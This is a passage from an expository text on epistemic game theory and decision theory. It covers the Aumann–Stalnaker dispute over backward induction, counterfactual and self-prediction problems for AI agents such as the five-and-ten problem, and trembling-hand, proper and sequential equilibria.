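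At a round table on the subject in 1998, according to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Halpern set out to show that both were right. Aumann and Stalnaker agree that a player is substantively rational if, at every node, the player would be rational if play reached it, but they disagree about what "if play reached it" means.

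Halpern makes the difference visible by adding one thing to Aumann's model. A selection function takes a state w and a node v and names the state that would hold if play reached v. In the version given by Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, it has to meet three conditions:

1. Play reaches v in the selected state.
2. If play already reaches v in w, the selected state is w itself.
3. Everyone's plans from v onward are the same in the selected state as in w.

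Stalnaker checks whether a player is rational at an unreached node by moving to the selected state and using what the player would know there. Aumann stays in the original state and uses what the player knows in it.

The counterexample is another three-move game in which Ann moves first and third and Bob second. If Ann stops at node 1, both get 2. If Bob stops at node 2, both get 1. If Ann stops at node 3, both get 0, and if nobody stops, both get 3. By backward induction, Ann would continue at node 3, so Bob should continue at node 2 and Ann at node 1, and both get 3, the best outcome for each. The model has five states.

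| State | Ann at node 1 | Bob at node 2 | Ann at node 3 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | stop | stop | continue | 2 |
| w2 | continue | stop | continue | 1 |
| w3 | continue | stop | stop | 1 |
| w4 | continue | continue | continue | 3 |
| w5 | continue | continue | stop | 0 |

Ann always knows which state she is in. So does Bob, except that he can't tell w2 and w3 apart.

Suppose the true state is w1, where Ann stops at once and both get 2. Neither player considers any other state possible, so whatever is true in w1 is common knowledge there. We check the three nodes to see whether the players are substantively rational in Stalnaker's sense.

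- **Node 1.** Play reaches this node, so we stay in w1. Ann knows that Bob would stop at node 2, which would give her 1. She takes 2, which is rational.
- **Node 2.** The selected state must be one where play reaches node 2, Bob stops there and Ann would continue at node 3. Only w2 fits. In w2, Bob can't rule out w3, where Ann would stop at node 3 and leave him with 0. He doesn't know that continuing is better than taking 1, so stopping is rational.
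- **Node 3.** The selected state is w4, where Ann continues and gets 3 instead of 0, which is rational.

Both players are substantively rational in w1, and this is common knowledge, yet Ann doesn't make the backward induction move. By Aumann's standard, however, Bob is not rational at node 2. In w1 he knows that Ann would continue at node 3, and so that continuing would get him a payoff of 3, which makes his plan to stop a mistake.

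The example works because seeing Ann continue at node 1 would change Bob's mind. In w1 he knows that she would continue at node 3, but after that move he would no longer be sure. His doubt would be reasonable, because in w1 he plans to stop at node 2 and she knows it, so continuing at node 1 would lower her payoff by 1. Having seen her make one bad move, he can't exclude another. He stops if he thinks the chance that she would continue at node 3 is below one third. Ann can foresee this, so she is right to stop at node 1 and take her 2.

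The game also shows that the problem goes beyond Reny's inconsistency. Backward induction passes through all three nodes here, so players who followed it would never reach a node where they had to give up their common knowledge of rationality. The players can still get stuck at (2, 2), because each has a rational response to how the other would respond.

### The condition that restores backward induction

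Halpern found a fourth condition on the selection function that brings Aumann's conclusion back:

4. If a player considers some course of play from v onward possible in the selected state, the player already considered it possible in w.

Under this condition, a surprise can't lead a player to consider new possibilities for later play. The counterexample violates the condition because Bob considers it possible in w2, but not in w1, that Ann would stop at node 3.

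The proof again works back from the end of the tree. Suppose rationality in Stalnaker's sense is common knowledge, and we have already shown that everyone plans the backward induction moves after node v. Suppose also that the player at v plans a different move. That player is rational in the selected state, so some possibility they consider there makes their plan at least as good as the backward induction move. By the fourth condition, they already considered the same later play possible in the original state. But in every state they considered possible in the original state, everyone follows backward induction after v, so the backward induction move is strictly better. This contradicts the assumption that their plan was rational. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the reverse of the fourth condition also holds, so that a surprise doesn't change which later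 play the players think possible.

Whether the condition is reasonable depends on why a player made a surprising move. If Ann's hand slipped, her move gives Bob little evidence about what she will do at node 3, and he has no reason to change his prediction. (Game theorists model such slips as trembles, which are small probabilities of making an unintended move.) If she misunderstood the game or doesn't care about the payoffs, her move gives him a good deal of evidence. The assumption that both players are rational doesn't settle which explanation Bob should prefer.

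Other attempts at reconciliation also depend on what the players would keep believing. *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) works in Aumann's framework and finds that backward induction requires only that each player know that players are rational at later nodes, not at earlier ones. Bob could then see Ann's first move as a blunder and still trust her at node 3, as he also does under the later idea of belief in future rationality. Binmore eventually argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. De Bruin's *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games* (2008) criticises both sides. It argues that Aumann's defence treats the whole game as a single event but uses a principle of rationality that doesn't fit that treatment, while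 Reny's attack treats the game as a series of moments but relies on implausible policies for revising beliefs.

### What a move causes and what it reveals

One might think that if Bob knew at the start that Ann would continue at node 3, he should still believe it at node 2. Her move at node 1 doesn't affect the payoffs at node 3, and her plan for node 3 is the same in w1 and w2.

This confuses two readings of "if node 2 were reached". On the causal reading, we ask what would happen if Ann continued at node 1. The third condition on the selection function guarantees that her plan for node 3 would stay the same. On the evidential reading, we ask what someone should conclude on learning that she had continued. Bob could reasonably conclude that she isn't the player he took her for, even if he would be wrong, as he is in w2.

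The same difference exists in ordinary language, in pairs of sentences that *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* traces to the philosopher Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true for anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much stronger claim, and most people who accept the first reject the second.

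Stalnaker's own warning about the two readings concerns games with three or more players. Some theorists require that a player who learns what one opponent chose must not treat it as evidence about what another opponent chose. Stalnaker thinks one could justify this as a general rule only by confusing causal with evidential reasoning. If the opponents choose separately, neither choice can affect the other, but learning one choice can still give a third player evidence about the other.

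An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, due to Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, shows that the difference can determine which action is best. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, each without seeing the other's choice. Charles has three options. The first pays him 3 if Ann chooses up, the second pays him 3 if she chooses down, and the third pays him 2 if Ann and Bob choose up and left or down and right. Otherwise he gets nothing.

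Suppose Charles thinks that Ann and Bob learned the game from the same teacher, so he expects them to choose either up and left or down and right, with equal probability. The third option is then worth 2 to him and the others 1.5 each. If he had to treat the two choices as independent, the third option could never be best. If he thinks Ann will choose up with probability a, where a is at least one half, the probability that they choose one of those two pairs is at most a. The third option is then worth at most 2a, while the first is worth 3a. In both cases, Charles knows that Ann's choice doesn't influence Bob's.

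Ann needs both readings to evaluate her first move. She wants to know what continuing would cause, and one effect is that Bob would see the move and draw a conclusion from it. In w1, that conclusion makes him stop, so Ann doesn't get the 3. She doesn't need to treat her move as evidence about herself, because she already knows her plan for node 3.

### The value of an excluded option

In Halpern's game, continuing at node 1 in w1 is worth 1 to Ann, because Bob would lose confidence in her and stop. It would be worth 3 if he had to keep his original prediction about node 3. The two theorems don't conflict, because they attach different meanings to "if play reached this node". The payoffs and the statement that rationality is common knowledge are the same in both cases, so an agent that knew only these could not work out whether continuing was worth 1 or 3.

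An AI agent that has ruled out one of its own actions also needs something like a selection function to specify what would be true if it took that action. In the five-and-ten problem, the natural choice is to keep the universe's program fixed and change only the agent's output. The proof-searching agent has no such rule and relies on the logical "if-then" instead.

Game theorists have met this mistake too, in a paradox that Giacomo Bonanno published in 1991 and that Dekel and Gul discuss. An agent chooses between option a, which pays $100, and option b, which pays nothing. Bonanno's principle of rationality says that an agent doesn't take an option if taking it implies getting at most y, taking another option implies getting at least x, and x is greater than y. So the agent doesn't take b. But then "if the agent takes b, it gets at least $1,000" is vacuously true, and the same principle implies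 that the agent doesn't take a either. Since it has to take one of them, rationality is impossible. The five-and-ten agent also relies on a vacuously true "if-then", but it ends up with a bad choice instead of a contradiction.

Dekel and Gul conclude that an agent who considers deviating can't expect assumptions about its own behaviour to keep holding. That leaves open what the agent should believe instead. The agent with two hypotheses about its ten-dollar bills, for example, gave up the hypothesis that it always takes the 5, and was left with one on which the tens are nearly always fake. It treated its own action as evidence about the bills, much as Bob treats Ann's move as evidence about Ann. Bob has good reason to do this, because he wants to know what kind of player Ann is. But the agent wants to know what it would get by taking the 10, and taking a genuine bill doesn't make it fake.

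The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole wrote that a key difference between games and individual decisions is that events of probability zero are irrelevant to a single decision-maker, while in a game it matters what would happen if someone played differently. Stalnaker, who quotes them, thinks the difference comes only from how the two theories are usually written down. The example of the agent with the ten-dollar bills supports his view. The agent faces no other players, yet it loses five dollars a day because of its beliefs about an action it never takes.

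## Predicting other players and predicting oneself

Game theory mostly avoids the difficulty that the agent with the ten-dollar bills runs into. Each player has beliefs about what the others will do and uses them to compare the moves she could make. She has no beliefs about which move she will make, so such beliefs can't mislead her. This approach assumes that the others would do the same whatever she did, which may be false of AI agents.

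### Changing one move and holding the rest fixed

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability b, cooperating is worth 2b to her and defecting is worth 3b + (1 - b) = 1 + 2b. Defecting is better by 1, whatever b is. This comparison involves a unilateral deviation, in which one player's move changes while the others' moves, and that player's beliefs about them, stay fixed.

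This calculation doesn't use the probability that Ann herself will cooperate. Even if she is certain that she will defect, cooperating has a definite value of 2b, which doesn't depend on what she expects to do. The method therefore passes the first and third of the tests for valuing impossible options. Passing the second, which requires the right value, depends on whether b would stay the same.

Some models do include the player's own act. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) describes one that Robert Aumann published in 1987. As in Aumann's later model, each state specifies a strategy for every player, but each player also starts with a probability for every state. The players then learn their own strategies and update their beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule. A player is rational if no other strategy would do better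 given those updated beliefs.

Suppose Ann starts out thinking it equally likely that both players will cooperate and that both will defect. When she learns that she will cooperate, she becomes certain that Bob will too, so she expects 2. Aumann's model classes her as irrational because she would get 3 by defecting if Bob still cooperated. Had she learned that she would defect, however, she would have expected only 1, so conditioning on each act in turn favours cooperating. The model conditions her belief about Bob on the act she chooses, then holds that belief fixed when evaluating the alternative, instead of conditioning on the alternative as well.

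### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Some philosophers think that Ann shouldn't have probabilities for her own options, at least while she is deciding. The best-known defence of this view is Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of the options a probability of zero or one. The strong thesis is that the person gives them no probabilities at all.

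Even the weak thesis is hard to reconcile with common knowledge of rationality, which implies that Ann knows she is rational. If she can work out which moves are rational, she knows she won't make the others. Rabinowicz thinks game theory usually needs to assume only that everyone believes everyone *else* is rational, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. In a game where everyone moves once, at the same time, Ann doesn't need a view about her own rationality to choose.

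Wolfgang Spohn gave two arguments for the strong thesis in the 1970s. The first relies on measuring probability by betting. If someone considers $7 a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, their probability of rain is 0.7. Rabinowicz's reconstruction shows that this method fails for bets on one's own acts. Suppose Ann prefers option B to option A by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain her 5, more than the 4 she loses by giving up B, so she takes the bet and does A. A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she refuses it. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds in both cases, but her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so no ratio measures how likely she thinks she is to do A.

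Spohn's other argument is that these probabilities play no role in decisions. People choose the option they like most, whatever its probability, so we couldn't infer the probabilities from their choices.

Levi's argument also begins with a bet. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does A. She can take the bet and do A, so she loses nothing at any price up to 10. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain to do A. But Levi holds that an option isn't available to someone who is certain not to take it. Only the best option would then be available, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by giving up probabilities for the options Ann is choosing between.

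Rabinowicz accepts that people have no proper betting rates for their current options, but he blames the method of measurement. A bet on one's own act changes one's reasons for acting, so it disturbs what it was meant to measure. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives an example outside decision-making. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

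Hájek also disputes the other steps in Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain of being rational, and someone who is certain of choosing the best option may still have to work out which option that is. If Levi means an ideal reasoner who sees the answer at once, then on Hájek's view that reasoner does not deliberate, so there is no deliberation to crowd out prediction. Someone who is certain to order the red wine is also still able to order the white.

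Levi's reply concedes more than its title suggests. He argues that probabilities for one's own options are useless if they can't be used to calculate expected values, but he doesn't claim that assigning them is incoherent. He also allows that an option can have probability zero and still be a serious possibility, just as an endless series of fair coin tosses could come up heads every time. An AI agent could therefore still be deliberating, in Levi's sense, about an action to which it assigns probability zero, but not about one it has proved it won't take.

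The philosopher James Joyce goes furthest in the other direction. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that he thinks a deliberating agent must have beliefs about what it will decide. On his view, these beliefs are self-fulfilling. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident of choosing it, and that confidence is evidence that it will. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain what it will do. Yet Joyce agrees with Spohn that the probability of an act must not affect its value, and he thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." He adds that, while deciding, agents may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

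Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about words, since what Joyce counts as a belief about one's decision is what others call an intention. They also describe an easily built agent for which the strong thesis fails. It consists of a person and a digital assistant that estimates the person's next actions from past behaviour. AI agents with self-models, like those of Meulemans and colleagues, are already built this way. For their designers, the useful part of the debate is Spohn and Joyce's agreement that a self-prediction must not become a reason for acting. Eve broke this rule in Newcomb's problem by ignoring the option she had given probability zero.

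Removing the self-model wouldn't necessarily remove the self-prediction, because beliefs about other things can imply it. Rabinowicz gives the formula. If E is some event whose probability depends on whether the agent does A, then

P(A) = [P(E) - P(E given not A)] / [P(E given A) - P(E given not A)]

In Newcomb's problem, let A be taking one box and E the event that the opaque box is full. With the same predictor as before, E has probability 0.99 given A and 0.01 otherwise. If the agent is 70 per cent sure that the box is full, the formula gives 0.69 / 0.98, so the agent is committed to a probability of about 0.70 that it will take one box. Levi responds that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, isn't a proper decision problem. That response may be reasonable for a philosopher, but an AI agent whose code someone else has read can't opt out of the situation.

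### Actions as inputs to a model

Michael Cohen's draft essay on AI systems trained to imitate people, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argues that the difficulty comes from seeking the wrong kind of model. The world has no inputs or outputs, but an agent's model of it needs them so that the agent can ask what each action would lead to. Cohen thinks a model without them can't provide an answer. He criticises Demski and Garrabrant, among others, for seeking such a model, and takes the lack of a full formal proposal as some evidence that there can't be one.

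If the action is an input, the agent never has to ask how probable its own act is. In the five-and-ten problem, it enters "take the 10" and the model returns 10. This is the game theorist's unilateral deviation in the form of software, and it makes spurious proofs about the agent's own choice irrelevant. (Cohen also allows a model that produces actions as random outputs, on which the agent can condition. That version brings back the division by zero whenever an action has probability zero.)

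Treating an action as an input to a model becomes a problem when the agent's choice appears in more than one place. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself that receives the same information. If the input controls only the agent's own move, the model must predict the copy's move separately, and defecting still yields 1 more, as before. But two identical deterministic programs with the same information make the same move, so the only possible results are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. The model omits the fact that both moves come from one program. It also omits similar information about a predictor who has run the agent's code or a rival who has read it. The main reply from embedded agency is therefore that one must decide where in the world the agent is before using its action as an input, and there may be several correct locations.

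A designer could connect the input to every copy. Cohen considers such a rule, under which the chosen action would overwrite the output of every version of the agent's program inside the model. He doubts that training would favour the rule in the case he is discussing, where the agent's actions have so far affected only a limited computing environment. He also says that the physical rules inside a model never determine how its inputs affect it. That seems right, so someone has to supply the connection as a further assumption. Experience can test this assumption if the agent has tried both actions, but if it has always taken the same one, many connections fit its experience equally well and can imply different results for the other action.

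### Translucent players and perfect prediction

Some game theorists have dropped the assumption that other players' moves stay fixed when one player considers switching strategy. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, 2018) studies players who think others might notice a change in their plans. Ann may believe, for example, that if she decided to defect, Bob would notice something in her manner and defect too. The model uses a kind of selection function for a player's own choices, which specifies the state that would hold if the player switched strategy.

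Suppose Ann expects Bob to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would detect it with probability t and defect as well. Defecting is worth 3(1 - t) + t = 3 - 2t to her and cooperating is worth 2, so she cooperates if t is above one half. The usual theory is the special case where t is zero.

Halpern and Pass ask what follows if each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, believes that the others believe this, and so on. They find that these assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. They remove such strategies and repeat the test on those that remain until there are none left to remove. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can yield as much as 2 while defecting guarantees only 1, so both strategies survive. The theory allows either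 choice because it lets players believe almost anything about how others would react.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, goes to the other extreme. He assumes that players predict each other correctly in every possible world, including the worlds in which one of them acts differently. One of his examples is this game, with the moves renamed:

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
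|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Ann: middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Ann: bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, which pays (5, 6). Fourny's method removes outcomes that a player would have had reason to avoid:

1. Ann can make sure of at least 5 by playing bottom, and Bob can make sure of at least 3 by playing right. Any outcome that pays either of them less is out. This leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6).
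2. If Ann plays top, the only remaining outcome pays her 6, so she would not settle for 5. If Bob plays left, the only remaining outcome pays him 8, so he would not settle for 5 or 6.
3. Only top and left remains, and it pays (6, 8).

Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium. Ann could get 7 by switching to bottom if Bob stayed at left, but Fourny assumes that Bob would have predicted the switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same steps leave only mutual cooperation. Fourny proves that a game has at most one such outcome when no player is indifferent between two outcomes, though some games have none. He suggests that the theory could suit machines that know each other's code.

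The assumption requires much more than a good record. Suppose Bob predicts "top" every time without looking at anything. If Ann always plays top, he is never wrong, but he would be wrong if she played bottom, and she could then collect her 7. A predictor who runs Ann's program would predict the change. An agent that sees only a perfect record can't tell which kind of predictor it faces, because their predictions would differ only if it made a move it never makes.

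Perfect prediction may also be impossible if the predictor has to announce its prediction, since the agent could then do the opposite. Fourny notes that people who learn of a prediction can make it false, so a correct prediction has to account for its own effect. A blog post, *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), considers the more general claim that a free agent can't always be predicted, even by someone who has full information about it and even if its choices aren't random.

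### Different action, different source code

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI theory, proposes another way to link an agent's act to the rest of the world. She suggests that if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different. Supposing that the five-and-ten agent's actual code returns 10 is contradictory, but supposing that the agent runs another program, one that takes the 10, is not.

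This also restores the information that a single input loses. If the agent's code had been different, an exact copy would have been different too, and a predictor who read the code would have read different code. But programmers usually write the code before the agent acts, so a different choice now would imply that the past had also been different.

Philosophers have had the same argument about people in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains that one view imagines a different act by keeping the past and allowing a tiny violation of the laws just before the act. Another keeps the laws and lets the past differ. A bet devised by Arif Ahmed shows how much can depend on which view one takes. In the bet, you can raise your arm or leave it down, and you are certain that the world is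 deterministic.

| | The past and the laws ensure that your arm stays down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Leave it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If we hold the past and the laws fixed, raising your arm is better by $9 in both columns, so by the usual causal calculation you should raise it. But if you raise your arm, the past and the laws can't have ensured that it would stay down, so you lose $1. If you leave it down, you win $1. Kment and Ahmed both think you should leave it down. If we replace "the past and the laws" with "your source code and its input", somebody could offer the bet to a program.

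On Kment's own theory, an agent should evaluate its options using evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts beyond its influence determine its act, and using causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't. It should then weight the two results by how likely it thinks each assumption is. A program that is certain its code determines its act would therefore use only evidential decision theory. If it also knows which act it will choose, the other acts have probability zero, so their values are again undefined.

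Taylor's proposal has a related problem if the agent knows its own code exactly, because the agent then gives every other program probability zero. The proposal also needs a rule for choosing the other program, since many programs take the 10, including the random one in a world of fake tens that misled the agent with two hypotheses. "My code would have been different" gives the right value only if replacing the program does not also change the bills.

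### Other agents and later selves

Beliefs about other agents are the easiest part of game theory to apply to AI agents. An AI agent that has to interpret another agent's surprising move is in Bob's position and can use whatever works for Bob. This holds even if the other agent is a program, as long as the first agent's own present choice isn't tied to what that program does.

An agent can often predict its own later choices as easily as other players' choices. At node 1 of the centipede game, Ann can predict what she would do at node 3 the same way Bob does. Levi explicitly allows people to take the same attitude to their own future choices as to other people's. Frank Ramsey, whose theory of probability Liu and Price discuss, made a similar exception in 1929, though he thought that one could treat a future voluntary act as a question of fact "only by dissociating one's future self". An agent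 can therefore assign a small probability to its later mistakes, or work out what it would believe after making one, without predicting what it is about to do.

The present act and anything connected with it remain hard to predict. Rabinowicz points out that the strong thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the current choice, including some future events. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight while believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. A deterministic program that will face the same input tomorrow, with no memory of today, is in a similar position, except that its two choices are certain to match. It can't predict tomorrow's choice without predicting today's, so treating its later self as another player doesn't help.

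## Trembles and the limit of vanishing mistakes

Bob has no defined belief at node 2 of the centipede only because he assigns exactly zero probability to Ann continuing. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed avoiding this by assuming that players sometimes make moves by accident, so that play has some chance of reaching every node. He then asked what rational players would do as these trembles become ever rarer. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) describes this as treating perfect rationality as the limit of imperfect rationality.

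### The perturbed game

An information set is a group of nodes that the player who moves there can't tell apart, for example because an opponent has just chosen in secret. In the entry and centipede games, every information set contains a single node.

Selten's construction has three steps:

1. Perturb the game. At each information set, the player suffers a "momentary insanity" with some small probability ε and then picks a move at random, with every move having some chance. A player who intends to choose move c with probability s(c) actually chooses it with probability (1 - ε) × s(c) + ε × m(c), where m(c) is the chance that a lapse leads to c. Lapses don't depend on what the player intended, and lapses at different information sets are independent.
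2. Find an equilibrium of the perturbed game. At every information set, the player must intend the best available move, allowing for everyone's lapses, including the player's own later ones.
3. Let the probabilities of a lapse shrink to zero. If the equilibria of the perturbed games approach some set of strategies, that set is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

In the entry game, suppose the entrant intends to stay out but enters by accident with probability ε. The incumbent's expected payoff is 2(1 - ε) - ε = 2 - 3ε if it plans to fight entry and 2(1 - ε) + ε = 2 - ε if it plans to accommodate. Both plans yield 2 when ε is zero, but accommodating is better by 2ε for every ε above zero, so the incumbent never intends to fight when such accidents are possible.

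The incumbent may still fight by accident, with probability δ. Entering is then worth 1 - 2δ to the entrant. If δ is below one half, this is more than the 0 it gets by staying out. So with small trembles the entrant intends to enter, and "enter, accommodate" is the only equilibrium left in the limit.

Selten proved in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided that players never forget what they knew or did. Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect. An equilibrium is perfect if at least one sequence of shrinking trembles leads to it, though other sequences may lead to different equilibria.

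### A separate agent at every node

Selten treated each player as a team, with a separate agent for every information set. The agents who move for Ann at nodes 1 and 3 of the centipede have the same payoffs, but they make mistakes independently. Game theorists call this version of a game its agent normal form.

It gives Bob the number he was missing. Suppose Ann intends to stop at both nodes, and slips with probability ε₁ at node 1 and ε₃ at node 3. If she continues at node 1, the probability that she would continue again is

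q = (ε₁ × ε₃) / ε₁ = ε₃

The probability q tends to zero as mistakes become rarer, so it eventually falls below one third and Bob stops. Because the model treats mistakes as independent, Bob learns nothing about Ann's next move from her first slip, however unlikely that slip was. If both moves had a single cause, such as a misreading of the rules, q would be 1 and Bob would continue. Experiments are needed to test whether people's mistakes are independent.

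It matters that Ann's agents tremble separately. Suppose instead that Ann trembles only once, when she picks a complete strategy, and plays "continue, continue" with probability ε and "continue, stop" with probability 2ε. Then q is exactly one third for any ε, so Bob is indifferent at node 2 and can continue with probability one third. Stopping at once is still a best reply for Ann, so this equilibrium, which Binmore used against backward induction, is trembling-hand perfect if players tremble over whole strategies. It isn't perfect in Selten's sense, because the agent at node 3 intends to stop, so q must go to zero as the trembles vanish.

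But splitting a player into agents has an odd consequence, which van Damme shows with a small game. Ann can pass the move to Bob or keep it. If she passes it, Bob's good move leads to (1, 2) and his bad one to (0, 0). If she keeps it, her good move leads to (1, 1) and her bad one to (0, 0). If she thinks she is more likely to slip than Bob, she will pass him the move, and trembling-hand perfection permits this. Yet she could guarantee herself 1, the most she can get, by keeping the move and choosing well.

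In 1984, Van Damme proposed a variant called quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other players' mistakes but not their own. It isn't clear that this is an improvement for a machine, because a machine whose hardware fails more often than another player's should let that player move instead.

### Costlier mistakes

Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) introduced proper equilibrium, which keeps the trembles over whole strategies but restricts their relative size. If one strategy gives a player a lower payoff than another, given what the other players do, the player must choose it with at most ε times the probability of the better one. As before, ε then goes to zero. The idea is that people take more care to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoff more.

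In the centipede, Bob continues with some positive probability p, if only by accident. "Continue, stop" is then worth 3p to Ann and "continue, continue" only 2p, so the second strategy must be at most ε times as likely as the first. That makes q at most ε / (1 + ε), which tends to zero, so Bob stops and Binmore's equilibrium fails, even though Ann has not been divided into agents. Van Damme reports more generally that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to a subgame perfect outcome in every game tree with that table. Ranking mistakes by how much they reduce a player's payoff therefore recovers much of the information about the order of moves that the table leaves out.

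The ranking is a psychological assumption that suits people better than computers. A fault in a memory chip is no less likely when its consequences would be worse. Selten and John Harsanyi later used trembles in which all mistakes are equally likely.

### Sequential equilibrium

When an information set contains several nodes, the player's best move may depend on which of them is the true one. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. They work with an assessment, which consists of everyone's strategies together with a probability for each node in each information set. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

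1. Sequential rationality: at every information set, the player's strategy is the best one from there on, given the player's beliefs there and the other players' strategies.
2. Consistency: some sequence of full-support strategies, which give every move a probability above zero, approaches the equilibrium strategies, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule yields along the sequence approach the beliefs in the assessment.

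In Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, trembles serve only to produce beliefs. Players need to choose well only in the limit, whereas Selten's players must choose well while they and others still make mistakes. If the two firms in the entry game had to choose at the same moment, "stay out, fight" would be a sequential equilibrium, because the incumbent would be sure that the entrant was staying out and would be indifferent between its plans. It would not be a perfect equilibrium, because fighting would be the worse plan if the entrant might enter by mistake. According to van Damme, the two concepts agree for almost all payoffs.

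A game from Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, shows how much freedom consistency leaves. Ann can stay out, which gives her 1 and Bob 2, or come in by the left or the right door. If she comes in, Bob guesses which door she used. He gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Ann gets 2 if he guesses left and 0 if he guesses right, whichever door she used.

Bob's information set has two nodes. If he assigns probability p to the left door, guessing left is worth p to him and guessing right is worth 1 - p, so he guesses left if p is above one half. If Ann stays out in equilibrium, we can use Bayes' rule to find p only after we choose her trembles.

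| Chance that Ann slips left | Chance that Ann slips right | Bob's p | Bob's guess | Ann's payoff from coming in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε² | ε | ε / (1 + ε), which tends to 0 | right | 0 |
| 3ε | ε | 3/4 | left | 2 |

When ε is 1/100, p is 1/101 in the first row. In the second row, p is 3/4 for every ε. Ann's slips vanish in the limit in both rows, but their ratio still determines Bob's belief. With the first set of trembles, Bob guesses "right", and Ann does well to stay out. With the second, he guesses "left", so Ann would rather come in, and staying out is not an equilibrium.

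"Ann stays out, Bob would guess right" is a sequential equilibrium because consistency requires only that *some* trembles support the beliefs. Myerson's rule doesn't help choose between the rows, because the two doors always give Ann the same payoff, so neither slip is worse for her than the other. Milchtaich points out that this equilibrium is also perfect and proper.

### What consistency rules out

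Consistency restricts how beliefs at different information sets can relate to each other. In an example from *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2014), Ann can end the game, play a, or play b. If she doesn't end it, Bob moves next without knowing which she played. He can end the game or pass the move to Charles, who doesn't know which she played either. Everyone expects Ann to end the game, and Bob to end it if she doesn't.

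In a sequential equilibrium, if Bob would be sure that Ann had played a, Charles can't be sure that she had played b once Bob passes the move on to him. Suppose Ann slips to a with probability x and to b with probability y, and Bob slips and passes the move on with probability z. The odds of a against b are x to y for Bob and xz to yz for Charles, which are the same odds. Bob couldn't see what Ann had done, so his slip is no evidence about it.

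Kreps and Wilson also gave an intuitive reason for consistency. A surprised player would replace the original theory of how people are playing with one that explains the surprise, and base their beliefs on the new theory. Kreps and Wilson claimed that this reasoning could justify every consistent belief, but Kreps and a co-author refuted the claim in 1987.

In the counterexample, as Milchtaich presents it, chance decides whether Ann or Charles moves first. Bob moves in between, and nobody knows the order. In equilibrium Ann and Charles both plan to quit at once, so Bob never gets to move. This equilibrium depends on Bob believing, if he does get to move, that Ann and Charles each have at least a one-third chance of being the player who moved first and didn't quit. Any theory on which it could have been either of them implies that both sometimes fail to quit. But one of them still has to move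 after Bob, and in equilibrium Bob chooses as if that player is certain to quit.

Van Damme thinks the problem is the idea that players reassess during play, since rational players who could foresee the play would have reassessed at the start. Trembles do avoid the contradiction. Ann's and Charles's chances of slipping both go to zero in the limit, so Bob can ignore a further slip, but he can still use the ratio of the two chances to infer who is more likely to have made the slip that has already happened.

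### A ranking in place of the limit

Infinite sequences of strategies are awkward to work with and hard to interpret. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, contrasts the clear meaning of sequential rationality with the "purely technical" notion of consistency. He replaces the sequences with an idea from the logic of belief revision, a ranking of all possible courses of play by their plausibility. The ranking follows three rules:

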